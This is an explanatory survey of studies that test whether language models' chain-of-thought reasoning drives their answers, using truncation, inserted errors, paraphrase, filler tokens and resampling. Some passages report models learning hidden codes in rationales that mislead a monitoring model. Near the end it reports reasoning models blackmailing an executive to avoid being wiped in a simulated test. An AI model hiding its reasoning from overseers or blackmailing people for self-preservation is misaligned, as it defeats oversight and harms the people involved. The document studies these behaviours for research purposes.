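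The errors that Gao and Yee and colleagues inserted were all changed numbers in math problems. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested a wider range of tasks on Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model from Google. In GSM8K, they changed numbers or operators. In MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks, they made changes such as ruling out the correct option, reversing a conclusion or confidently asserting a wrong answer. They inserted each mistake a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the rationale, and used only questions that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps.

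| Dataset | Accuracy before the edits | Silent recovery | Written recovery | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BBH | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The mistakes misled the model more often on the datasets that were harder for it. This fits the AOCs above, which were highest on AQuA and LogiQA, where the larger assistant was least accurate without a rationale.

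The split between silent and written recovery in this table is much less reliable than the last column. A second language model classified the recoveries, and the share it labeled silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of its instructions. Two people who classified 500 cases agreed 97.4% of the time, and they found fewer written recoveries than the language model had. Yee and colleagues had also tried to automate this step, but gave up because they couldn't make it accurate enough.

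The two studies also define a written recovery differently. Jia and Mu count a recovery as written only if the model explicitly points out the inconsistency. If a model redid 3 × 8 = 24 without comment, they would probably call the recovery silent, while Yee and colleagues would call it written. The 94.5% for Gemma and the 28% for GPT-4 on the same dataset are therefore not comparable.

Jia and Mu's results suggest that the type of mistake can matter a great deal on a particular task, even if its effect is small on average. They argue that the difficulty of the task matters far more, and in their statistical model difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and type for 0.8%. But on multistep arithmetic, one of the BBH tasks, changed numbers led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases, while verbal mistakes did so in at most 24.2%. On GSM8K the order was reversed, with 3.9% for changed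 numbers and 6.5% for verbal mistakes. Their types also don't distinguish copying from propagated errors, which made such a difference in GPT-4.

Chance may explain part of the increase with difficulty. When a model gets only 58% of questions right, more of its correct answers are lucky, and almost any disturbance could turn a lucky answer into a wrong one. But Jia and Mu found that continuations ending in a wrong answer repeated more of the inserted wording than those that silently recovered, so the mistakes must have had some influence.

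### Continuing or freezing the rationale

In the tests so far, the model always rewrote the rest of its rationale after the edit. The alternative is to freeze the rationale, changing one part and leaving everything after it as it was. This takes less compute and avoids the randomness of a new continuation, but it doesn't measure how the edit would affect the prediction by changing the rest of the rationale.

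Suppose we change 24% to 20% in the second sentence of the TV rationale and freeze the rest. The next sentence still says that 24% of 30% is 7.2%, and the last one still names choice (D). If the model answers (D), it may just have read the last sentence. The model may have needed the original second sentence to calculate 7.2%, but that result is now in the text. If we instead change only the last sentence to name choice (B), and the model answers (B), it has copied a conclusion that contradicts the preceding argument.

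Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, compared two such edits in four Qwen3 models, using questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They took rationales that had led to a correct answer and made one of two changes, keeping the rest of the rationale fixed. In the *answer swap*, they replaced the correct answer wherever it appeared in the rationale with the title of an irrelevant paragraph. In the *step deletion*, they removed the step that most resembled a sentence containing the needed evidence. The paragraphs remained in the prompt, so the model could have checked the rationale against them.

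| Model | Dataset | Wrong after answer swap | Gave the inserted title | Wrong after step deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | HotpotQA | 51.1% | 29.6% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 57.7% | 38.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 30.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | HotpotQA | 39.9% | 27.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | MuSiQue | 63.5% | 35.6% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | MuSiQue | 63.6% | 41.8% | 8.7% |
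| Qwen3-14B | MuSiQue | 60.8% | 38.5% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | MuSiQue | 46.9% | 30.5% | 7.7% |

In every case, swapping the answer did far more damage than deleting a supporting step. In more than a quarter of the swapped cases, the model answered with the inserted title. These models rely on the text, but much of that reliance seems to be copying the stated conclusion, so a change in half of the answers does not by itself show that they rely on their reasoning.

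The comparison may slightly understate how much the supporting steps matter, because the deletion left the correct answer in the rationale and the evidence in the prompt. Li and colleagues also tested the final line of the rationale separately from the rest. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B got 48.0% of answers exactly right with its full rationale, 46.0% with only the final line, 42.1% with everything except the final line, and 41.8% with no rationale. For this model, the earlier steps helped little, with or without the final line. Qwen3-14B scored 53.1% with the full rationale, 50.2% without the final line, and 43.7% with no rationale. Its earlier steps were evidently useful without the final line, though they may also have contained the answer.

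Whether a model follows its rationale also depends on how the experimenter asks for the answer. Li and colleagues edited the evidence so that it supported a different answer from the rationale. gpt-oss-20b followed the evidence in 24.0% of HotpotQA cases when it had to answer directly after the rationale, as part of its own reasoning, and in 78.0% when it received the same rationale and evidence in a new message. For two other models, most of the difference between the two methods came from the order of the text, because the new message put the evidence after the rationale.

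Lanham and colleagues ask for the answer in a new message after the continued rationale, while Jia and Mu avoid a new message because it would let the model work out the answer again from the question.

Letting the model reason again has an even larger effect. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-14B followed the evidence in only 14.1% of cases when it answered directly after the conflicting rationale, and in 12.9% when it was also told to check the rationale against the evidence. When it was given the old rationale as notes that might be wrong and could write new reasoning, it followed the evidence in 86.6% of cases. A frozen test can therefore make a model look far more dependent on a rationale than it would be if it could keep reasoning.

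To test whether a model uses the argument in its rationale, an experimenter should edit the argument and the conclusion separately. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) does this for models that grade mathematical solutions. Some of its edits damage the reasoning but keep the correct final answer, one changes only the final answer, and another replaces the answer with the same wrong number throughout the solution. The same edits would work on a model's own rationale. If the model's answer changes whenever the final line of the rationale changes, but never when the earlier steps do, the model is probably copying that line. To find out whether the earlier steps helped produce the final line, the experimenter has to delete it and let the model write it again.

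## Paraphrasing the rationale or replacing it with filler

If truncating the rationale or inserting a mistake changes the answer, the answer depends on something in the rationale, but not necessarily its meaning. Lanham and colleagues considered two alternatives. One is *encoded reasoning*, where the exact wording, such as the choice of synonyms or punctuation, carries information that the model can use but a human reader can't see. The other is *hidden computation*. A language model performs computation for every token in its context, so a longer text could let it do more internal work on the answer, whatever the text is about.

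To tell these apart, one test changes the wording and keeps the meaning, and another keeps the length and removes everything else:

| What improves the answer | Accuracy after a paraphrase | Accuracy with filler of the same length |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the rationale | Stays the same | Falls to the level without a rationale |
| Exact wording | Falls | Falls to the level without a rationale |
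| Extra computation | Stays the same | Stays the same |

A changed answer after a paraphrase counts against the rationale, because the argument is the same and should lead to the same answer. After an inserted mistake, by contrast, a changed answer is a sign that the model relies on its rationale.

### The paraphrase test

The experimenter takes the opening of a rationale (its first sentence, then its first two, and so on) and asks a language model to rewrite it, "conveying exactly the same information but using different wording". The paraphraser doesn't see the question, which makes it less likely to steer the text towards the right answer. The tested model then continues the rationale from the reworded opening, and the experimenter asks for the answer as before. Rewording the entire rationale would be a weak test because the ending usually states the answer, and an accurate paraphrase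 of "The correct answer is choice (D)" still names (D).

On almost all of the eight tasks, accuracy with a reworded opening closely matched accuracy with the original, however much of the text was reworded. Lanham and colleagues concluded that the phrasing was unlikely to encode information responsible for the gains in accuracy. However, rewording could remove only the accuracy that the rationale had added, and the rationale had added more than five points only on AQuA, so most of the evidence comes from that one task.

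The same-answer rate is a more sensitive measure. If the wording contained a code, paraphrasing only the opening of a rationale would destroy the part of the message written so far, and the model would have to start again. The same-answer rate should then stay flat or fall as the paraphrase covers more of the text. For most tasks it rose smoothly, presumably because a longer opening, even a reworded one, leaves the model less to write differently. The exceptions were six-sentence rationales on AQuA and LogiQA, where the curve was flatter over the early sentences. These are the two tasks on which the model relied most on its rationales. Lanham and colleagues argue that any code there can't matter much for accuracy, since accuracy held up.

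They looked for a code because training on human feedback might produce one. Such training might reward correct answers while implicitly penalizing length, which would favor packing more into fewer words. It might also discourage certain kinds of reasoning, which a model could then learn to disguise. A negative result for one assistant from 2023 is weak evidence about models that have since had much more training of this kind.

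### Repairs, damage and surviving codes

The test assumes that the paraphrase preserves the rationale's meaning, but it may not. Suppose a paraphraser shortens "Of those 30%, 24% own at least four TVs" to "24% own at least four TVs", and 24% is one of the answer options. Without the reference to the 30%, the model may well choose 24%. The experimenter would then suspect that the original wording contained a code, when the answer changed because of the paraphraser's mistake.

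Repairs to the rationale are harder to notice. Hiding the question stops the paraphraser from solving the problem, but it may still correct 3 × 8 = 22 to 24, because spotting that error doesn't require knowing what the 3 and the 8 stand for. In the example that Lanham and colleagues print, "Sound waves travel through matter" became "Sound waves require matter to travel", which is a stronger claim and happens to be true. Repairs can raise accuracy and offset losses elsewhere, so it is worth checking a sample of paraphrases by hand before interpreting an unchanged average. A paraphraser may also considerably shorten the long rationales that reasoning models produce.

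If the answer doesn't change, a code may still have survived the paraphrase. A light paraphrase replaces words but keeps the order of statements, the numbers and the general structure, any of which could carry information. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, came across such a code while training Qwen3-235B on GSM8K. They rewarded the model for answering correctly while writing rationales that misled another model. It learned to state the correct answer early, add a word such as "wait" or "however", and continue with bad reasoning to a wrong conclusion. The trained model used the cue word to retrieve the first answer, while the other model followed the text to the end. A paraphraser would probably change "however" to "but" and keep the rest in order, so the code would still work.

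Baherwani and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Mathew and colleagues in which badly specified rewards led models to pass each other hidden messages, and paraphrasing wasn't enough to prevent it. So a paraphrase test can only rule out codes that its paraphraser destroys. A heavier rewrite would destroy more codes but also change the meaning more often.

### The filler test

To test whether extra tokens help by giving the model room for hidden computation, Lanham and colleagues replaced the whole rationale with repeated "..." tokens, each a space followed by three periods. They started with none and added five at a time, up to the length of the longest of the 100 rationales sampled for the question. If the extra tokens alone helped, accuracy should have risen as more were added.

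It didn't rise on any task, and on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA it fell slightly. Here too, AQuA is the only task with much of a gain for the dots to reproduce. A useful way to report such a test is the share of the rationale's gain that filler recovers:

share = (accuracy with filler − accuracy without) / (accuracy with rationale − accuracy without)

On AQuA that share was about zero. On HellaSwag, where rationales lowered accuracy, the denominator is negative and the share means nothing.

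### Models trained to use filler

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, asked whether transformers, the architecture behind these language models, can't use dots or just haven't learned to. They trained a tiny four-layer Llama model with 34 million parameters on a puzzle called 3SUM. Given a list of digit tuples, the model has to determine whether any three of them sum to a multiple of 10 in every position. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. With twelve tuples of three digits each, the model reached 100% accuracy with dots before the answer. Without them it reached 66%, which Pfau and colleagues call near-random, despite five times as many passes through the training data.

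They also describe how dots could help. The model can use each dot to add one pair of tuples and, in a later layer, check whether a third tuple completes the sum. It can do this for all the dots in parallel, and at the answer token it only has to check whether any of them found a match. The model can't use dots to carry out a long series of steps in which each needs the result of the one before, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and a dot, unlike a written number, doesn't feed an intermediate result back into the first layer. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) gives an extreme case for an idealized transformer. To decide whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones, the transformer needs a written rationale about as long as the string. If it uses dots instead, the number it needs grows faster than any polynomial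 in the string's length.

On a second puzzle, which involved matching pairs, the best accuracy was 78.7% without intermediate tokens, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with written steps. Filler recovered about 91% of the gain from written steps.

Models had difficulty learning to use the dots. A model trained only on dots scored about 71% on 3SUM, no better than without them. Dots helped when the training data also included written solutions whose independent steps could be run in parallel. Solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they usually do in human reasoning, didn't transfer to dots in eight of nine runs. Pfau and colleagues therefore thought the language models of 2024 were unlikely to benefit from filler, though they didn't attribute this to a limit in the architecture.

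Researchers have also trained models on special tokens. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes earlier work in which "pause" tokens improved reasoning, and introduces abstract tokens that replace the written rationale. These abstract tokens have no readable meaning, so they can't be paraphrased.

### Recent models without special training

The 2023 result no longer holds in general. Baherwani and colleagues tested thirteen recent models on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations and on multiplying four-digit numbers. The models had to answer immediately, either directly or after the numbers from 1 to 100. Ten solved examples in the prompt had the same format. Some of the results, as percentages correct:

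| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

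The paper's largest gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is also the least reliable. The experimenters couldn't insert the filler into that model's answer themselves, and they warn of selection effects. Judging by its wide margin of error with filler, the result seems to rest on less than a tenth as many answers as the one for Opus 4.5.

The kind of filler matters too. Qwen3-235B gained nothing from counting, but other sequences improved its multiplication when the prompt included ten solved examples. Many of these sequences, such as random numbers, hurt its performance when the prompt contained no examples. A negative result with one kind of filler is therefore weak evidence that a model can't use filler at all.

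Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found that filler improved the accuracy of two open models when the prompt included five solved examples. DeepSeek V3 improved from 54% to about 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" On small systems of equations, DeepSeek V3 improved from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well on the Mozart-type questions, while scrambled sequences leveled off about ten points lower. They also cite a test by Ryan Greenblatt in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts.

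Results on ordinary benchmarks are less clear. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 points on MMLU and ARC, mostly in smaller models, from inserting characters such as spaces, tabs and dashes. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested seven models in early 2025 and found no improvement from padding the prompt with periods. DeepSeek V3 was one of the seven, so whether filler helps evidently depends on the task and the prompt as well as the model.

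Repeating the question did help in the same study, significantly improving accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark and never significantly reducing it. Unlike filler, a second copy gives every word in it access to the whole question. In the first copy, early words can't take account of later ones because the model reads from left to right. In one task, which asks for the 25th name on a list of 50, repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%. Repetition made little difference when the models were told to reason step by step (5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties), probably because rationales often begin by restating the question. So part of a rationale's benefit may come from this restatement rather than the steps after it. An experimenter could test this by replacing the rationale with a copy of the question.

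### Where the gain comes from

A gain from filler doesn't prove that the model used the extra tokens to work on the question. Brauer and colleagues have the best evidence that it sometimes does. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the model's internal state at the 100 dots from the run on the first question into the run on the second. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the second, and the model gave that answer in 13% of pairs. The dots must therefore have held information specific to the first question. By reading the internal states directly, they also found intermediate values such as a retrieved fact at the dots, and later the sum.

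By contrast, Baherwani and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B's gain on multiplication without solved examples remained when they blocked the filler from accessing any earlier text. The filler had no access to the question, so something other than computation on the question must have helped, perhaps a shift in attention or position. They therefore don't credit the gains to extra computation alone. A simple check is to put the filler before the question, where it can't use the question either. When Brauer and colleagues did this, the gain on their tasks disappeared.

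### Long runs of dots and the single "..."

Lanham and colleagues suspected that accuracy fell on two tasks because long strings of "..." are unlike anything in the model's training data. Other filler has reduced accuracy far more. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* found that more than 64 padding tokens severely reduced accuracy in three of its four models. In Qwen3.5-397B, lists of animals or colors cut multiplication accuracy from about 91% to almost zero because the model wrote long outputs instead of following the short answer format. Unfamiliar input can thus hide a benefit from extra computation, or change an answer for reasons unrelated to the missing rationale.

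In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replace the entire rationale with a single "..." because their earlier work found that filler without repetition gives more reliable measurements. They studied cases in which small Llama and Gemma models switched to a wrong or different answer because of a hint in the prompt but did not mention the hint in the rationale. When they replaced the rationale and kept the hint, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for Llama-3.2-3B. In the cases where the answer changed, the rationale had helped to produce the original answer even though it did not mention the hint.

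Zaman and Srivastava call such rationales faithful by this metric, but the metric measures reliance. Replacing the rationale with a single "..." is almost the same as removing it, and can't test for hidden computation because it leaves the model hardly any room for it. Using "..." may still be better than leaving a gap. In another model that Baherwani and colleagues trained, deleting a passage of reasoning about a different question lowered accuracy from 96.5% to 94.4%, and putting a single random token in its place restored accuracy completely.

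Even when filler doesn't help, the tokens of a real rationale may still carry hidden computation. Models are trained on far more sentences than strings of dots, so a model might use the positions of ordinary words for computation that the words don't describe. Unrelated natural text would be a closer comparison than dots, but neither Lanham and colleagues nor Baherwani and colleagues tried it as filler. Conversely, a model that can compute over dots doesn't necessarily do so when it can write out its steps. Brauer and colleagues compared dots with written steps in DeepSeek V3 on the systems of equations. The intermediate values were spread across the dots, whereas with written steps each value appeared in the internal states just before the model wrote it down, as expected if the model was working through the steps as written. They present this as a visual comparison on a single task.

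## Testing models that correct their own reasoning

Reasoning models write far more than the assistant that Lanham and colleagues tested, and they repeatedly review what they have written. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) divided the rationales of five models into steps, most of them single sentences. QwQ-32B's rationales averaged 456 steps on competition maths problems. The reasoning models in the study checked intermediate steps about 19 times per rationale and complete answers about 6 times.

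Self-correction makes edits to a rationale much harder to interpret. The model has many chances to catch an inserted mistake before it changes the answer, and it can write a deleted step again a few lines later.

### Errors that lead nowhere

Reasoning models also make many mistakes that no experimenter introduced. To trace their effects, Lee and colleagues had one language model link each step to the earlier steps it draws on, and another judge whether the step was correct. In the reasoning models, 79.6% of wrong steps had no connection to a final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of argument. Another 6.0% led to a correct answer, and only 14.4% led to a wrong one.

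If inserted mistakes fared the same way, they would change the answer about one time in seven, even in a model that derives its answers from its written steps. A random sentence in a long rationale often belongs to a line of reasoning that the model abandoned, so it makes more sense to edit a step that the final argument uses.

The links describe how the text reads, though, rather than what the model computed. For QwQ-32B, Lee and colleagues compared the links with a causal measure, which hides one step from the model and records how much its predictions for a later step change. This measure predicted the links hardly any better than a rule that connects each step to its nearest neighbours. A step that looks unused could therefore still have influenced the answer, so the 79.6% does not measure reliance.

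### Separating the rationale from the answer

In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) use the term "thinking draft" for the long rationale a model writes before its final explanation and answer. They tested separately whether the draft's steps affect its conclusion and whether the final answer follows that conclusion. They ran these tests with six open models on GPQA and on MMLU questions about global facts.

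Xiong and colleagues tested the steps by inserting a false restatement of the answer options at the start, middle or end of the draft. One version moved every option to the next letter, so a model that accepted it should also move its conclusion by one letter. Another put a mistake into the option that the draft favoured, so a model that accepted it should choose something else. The model then finished the draft, and a language model judged whether the draft explicitly corrected the insertion or followed it. The researchers counted a case as faithful if the model corrected the insertion and kept its conclusion, or followed it and changed its conclusion as expected.

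This measure improves on the same-answer rate because it counts an unchanged answer in the rationale's favour only if the text explains why the answer didn't change. The models averaged 46% to 58% on GPQA and 49% to 68% on MMLU.

QwQ-32B handled the inserted shifted options faithfully in 40% of GPQA cases when they were phrased as an ordinary next step, and in 69% when they were phrased as a second look at the question. The false information was the same both times, so a study that used only one phrasing could have reported either figure as the model's faithfulness.

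To test the answer, Xiong and colleagues added a new ending to the draft in favour of a different option. Some endings just asserted that this option was correct, and others gave a short argument for it. The table shows how often the final answer matched the new ending, averaged over both kinds of ending and over answers with and without an explanation:

| Model | GPQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| R1-32B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | 41% | 82% |
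| OR1 (R1-32B after reinforcement learning) | 30% | 50% |
| QwQ-32B | 20% | 13% |

The paper's conclusion that reinforcement learning makes the answer depend less on the draft doesn't follow from the low figures for OR1 and QwQ-32B. Only the draft's ending had changed, and everything before it still supported the original answer. A model that considered the whole draft should reject an ending that contradicts the rest. QwQ-32B may have ignored its draft, or it may have relied on the several hundred unchanged steps.

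The study also measures "draft reliance", the share of cases in which the model gives the same answer whether it explains itself after the draft or has to answer at once. This differs from reliance as defined here, because a model that ignored the draft and always gave the same answer would score 100%. QwQ-32B had the highest score on GPQA, 84%, even though it followed the new endings least often. The comparison still shows that the explanation after the draft can change the answer. When the new ending was a bare assertion, a 7-billion-parameter distilled model followed it in 77% of GPQA cases if it had to answer at once, but in only 23% if it could explain itself first.

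### Recovery from seven kinds of edit

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) ran the largest test of recovery. They used nine open reasoning models and only problems that all nine had solved: 600 from maths olympiads, 231 in science and 326 in logic. They cut each rationale after roughly 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of its length, made one edit there, and let the model continue eight times. They counted a model as having recovered if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

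Two of the seven edits were harmless: a correct step from another model, and a paraphrase of the whole rationale so far. Two were noise: random characters scattered through a step, and a Wikipedia paragraph in place of a step. The other three were misleading: a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, and the opening of a rationale on an unrelated topic.

One problem asks for a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times itself when a 5 is placed in front of it. (The answer is 64, since 564 = 9 × 64 − 12.) When a paragraph about slavery and the US Constitution interrupted the rationale, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Wait, hold on, that's about slavery and the Civil War" and went back to the problem.

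Most models recovered almost every time. For edits made 30% of the way through the rationale, the recovery rate was 99.3% for QwQ-32B, 94.0% for an 8-billion-parameter distilled model and 65.3% for one with 1.5 billion parameters. The edits probably did less damage to the smallest model than its rate suggests, because a weak model can solve a problem once by luck and then fail most of eight further attempts without any edit. Recovery also depended little on which model had written the rationale. QwQ-32B recovered 97.1% of the time when it continued the smallest model's rationales, and the smallest model recovered 67.1% of the time when it continued QwQ-32B's.

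Recovery often took a lot of extra text. The table shows the change in the length of the rationale, leaving out the inserted text:

| Model | Correct step | Paraphrase | Wikipedia text | Random characters | Wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +14% | −37% | +665% | +111% | +32% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0% | −60% | +124% | +34% | +9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | +5% | −61% | +57% | +18% | +20% |
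| Llama-Nemotron-8B | +9% | +238% | +158% | +78% | +18% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +1% | −62% | +54% | +6% | +10% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | +404% | +331% | +625% | +502% | +390% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +5% | −35% | +159% | +10% | +14% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | +6% | −22% | +53% | +7% | +9% |
| QwQ-32B | +8% | −44% | +167% | +6% | +16% |

Wikipedia text lengthened the rationale by more than half in all nine models, but random characters did so in only three. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote about five times as much as before even after a correct step, so for that model the interruption seems to matter more than the edit's content. von Recum and colleagues write that paraphrasing shortened rationales by about 60% in most models, but their figures show this for three of the nine. Four others shortened theirs by less, and two more than tripled them.

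Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit. By the logic of Lanham and colleagues' paraphrase test, this could mean that the exact wording carried hidden information. A more mundane explanation is that the paraphraser removed many expressions of doubt, such as "let me check", and the models continued in the same confident style. Doubt appeared in 15.3% of sentences in unedited rationales, but in only 6.8% in the paraphrased text and 7.6% in the models' own continuations of it. Paraphrases of a reasoning model's text should keep these phrases, or the test will confuse the effect of new wording with the effect of less checking.

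However, doubt may be only part of the explanation. Von Recum and colleagues added the word "Wait" after edits near the start of the logic rationales. Recovery rose by 20.5 points when the edit was an unrelated opening, but by only 3 points when it was a paraphrase.

### Off-policy edits

In the problem about the two-digit number, the 14-billion-parameter model also wrote "Wait" after the correct step from another model. It then worked out that the step was right and carried on. The model had no mistake to react to, but it had not written the step itself.

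Such an insertion is an *off-policy edit*, meaning it adds text to the rationale that the model would have been unlikely to write there itself. The objection is that the model may respond to the strangeness of the text rather than its content. If so, its response shows how it treats odd text but reveals very little about the original sentence's role.

Some figures in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* seem to support the objection. After a false sum was inserted into their rationales, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 recovered silently on 55–78% of GSM8K problems. In unedited runs, a right answer followed a wrong rationale on less than 2% of problems. But most unedited rationales were correct, so the models had few errors to recover from. When an unedited rationale ended in a wrong result, the models gave the right answer in about 7–11% of cases.

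This large gap could be due to problem difficulty rather than strangeness. Models make their own mistakes mostly on problems that are hard for them, whereas the experimenters also inserted false sums into easy problems.

### An edit that changes the mechanism

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that an edit can change how a model uses the step under test. They had GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the rationale runs 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. They changed a digit in the second sum to make it 611 + 30, and checked whether the model continued with 641 or with the original 541. Over 256 problems, the model gave the number that followed from the edit only 21.1% of the time. On the usual reading, it mostly ignored the rationale at this step.

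They then repeated the test while controlling the model's *attention*, which determines how much each position in the text draws on each earlier one. They recorded attention patterns on 20 other problems and forced the model to use those patterns on the edited rationales:

| Attention during the edited run | Result followed the edit |
|---|---|
| Free to adapt | 21.1% |
| Fixed to patterns from unedited runs | 73.3% |
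| Fixed to patterns from edited runs | 14.7% |

Holding the attention patterns fixed can't by itself explain the jump to 73.3%, because the patterns from edited runs gave such a low figure. It seems that the model normally uses the written number but relies on other sources when the number looks wrong. The same step can therefore seem essential or nearly irrelevant, depending on the intervention.

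A further experiment by Kang and colleagues fits this account. They changed the model's internal representation of the number at one layer at a time, without editing the text. Changes at layers 5 to 19 usually carried through to the result, but not those at earlier layers. An edit to the text enters before the first layer, which gives the model the most opportunity to detect it.

Neither 21.1% nor 73.3% measures the step's true importance, since a model with fixed attention is also in an artificial state. The effect was weaker for most other steps, and GPT-OSS-20B may be able to do such sums without written reasoning. It also isn't clear that strangeness caused the shift, because the text just before the edit still contained 111 + 400 = 511, and the model could have reacted to the contradiction. Changing both numbers would avoid this problem.

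In a hand-labelled sample of 60 free continuations after such edits, the model explicitly corrected the error in 44 and carried it through to the end in 2. In the other 14, it reached the right answer by working around the error or overriding it. Kang and colleagues point out that even the 44 corrections are ambiguous, because the model may have been responding to the incorrect sum itself or to a conflict with an answer it already had.

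### Resampling

An experimenter can avoid most of the strangeness by having the model write the replacement text itself. This is *resampling*. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, use it to measure the effect of a single sentence:

1. The experimenter cuts the rationale just before the sentence and keeps everything above the cut.
2. The model continues from there to a final answer, 100 times.
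3. The experimenter keeps the continuations that begin with a sentence of a different meaning. (A small language model turns sentences into vectors, and a similarity below the median counts as different.)
4. The experimenter compares the answers in these continuations with the answers the model gives when the original sentence stays in place.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/Q(a)), measures the difference. Here P(a) is the share of continuations with answer a when the sentence is absent, and Q(a) is the share when it is present. The divergence is zero if the shares are identical for every answer.

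This procedure keeps the content out at only one point. In a stricter version, the experimenter also discards every continuation in which a similar sentence appears later. To measure how hard the content is to remove, the experimenter finds the most similar sentence in a new continuation, cuts the text just before it, and resamples, repeating these steps until the content stays absent. *Resilience* is the number of times the content came back.

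Take the question about TV owners, where 24% of the 30% who own a TV own at least four, and suppose the sentence is "I need to take 24% of the 30%." Some invented counts:

| Continuations | Number | Answered (D), 7.2% | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence in place | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Different sentence at the cut | 60 | 51 | 85% |
| Different sentence, but the idea returns later | 45 | 43 | 96% |
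| Different sentence, and the idea never returns | 15 | 8 | 53% |

Of the new continuations, 40 began with much the same sentence as before, and 60 began with a different one. In 15 of those 60, the idea never appeared, and only 53% of these answered (D), a divergence of 0.44. In the other 45, the model had the same idea later. Replacing the sentence therefore seems to make little difference across all 60, where 85% answered (D), against 90% with the original sentence, a divergence of 0.01. If the experimenter follows one continuation, and the idea returns after the first and second cuts but not after the third, its resilience is 2.

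Macar and colleagues applied this to a simulated office in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. They took 20 rationales that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. With a single cut, every kind of sentence had a similar effect. With the stricter version, sentences that planned the threat had a larger effect than the others. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a person reading the transcript would probably have taken for the motive, had almost no effect (a divergence of 0.001–0.003) and disappeared after about one to four rounds.

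### Resampled and handwritten sentences compared

The same paper tests the objection to off-policy edits. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. They wrote some themselves and took others from another model or from the same model in a different context. For the on-policy condition, they sampled candidate sentences from the model at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning.

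The off-policy sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail, while some of the resampled ones eliminated it. Results were similar in a whistleblowing scenario. Researchers who test only off-policy sentences might therefore miss the effect of ethical objections that a language model generates itself.

The text immediately after the insertion shows a less dramatic difference, and in maths problems the pattern partly reverses:

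| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Maths: no effect | Maths: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In maths, the models ignored handwritten sentences least often and resampled sentences most often. So we can't assume that handwritten edits always understate a rationale's influence, and that objection is weaker against the many studies that insert mistakes into maths solutions.

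It is also uncertain why resampled sentences worked better in the office scenarios. They may have worked better because they were more relevant. A sentence the model writes at a given point usually refers to what came just before, as "However, that's speculative" does, whereas "Not sure." could go anywhere. Macar and colleagues also built insertions with an agent that could see how probable each word was to the model. These still did worse than resampled sentences, which counts against the simplest version of the objection, that insertions do worse only because their words are improbable.

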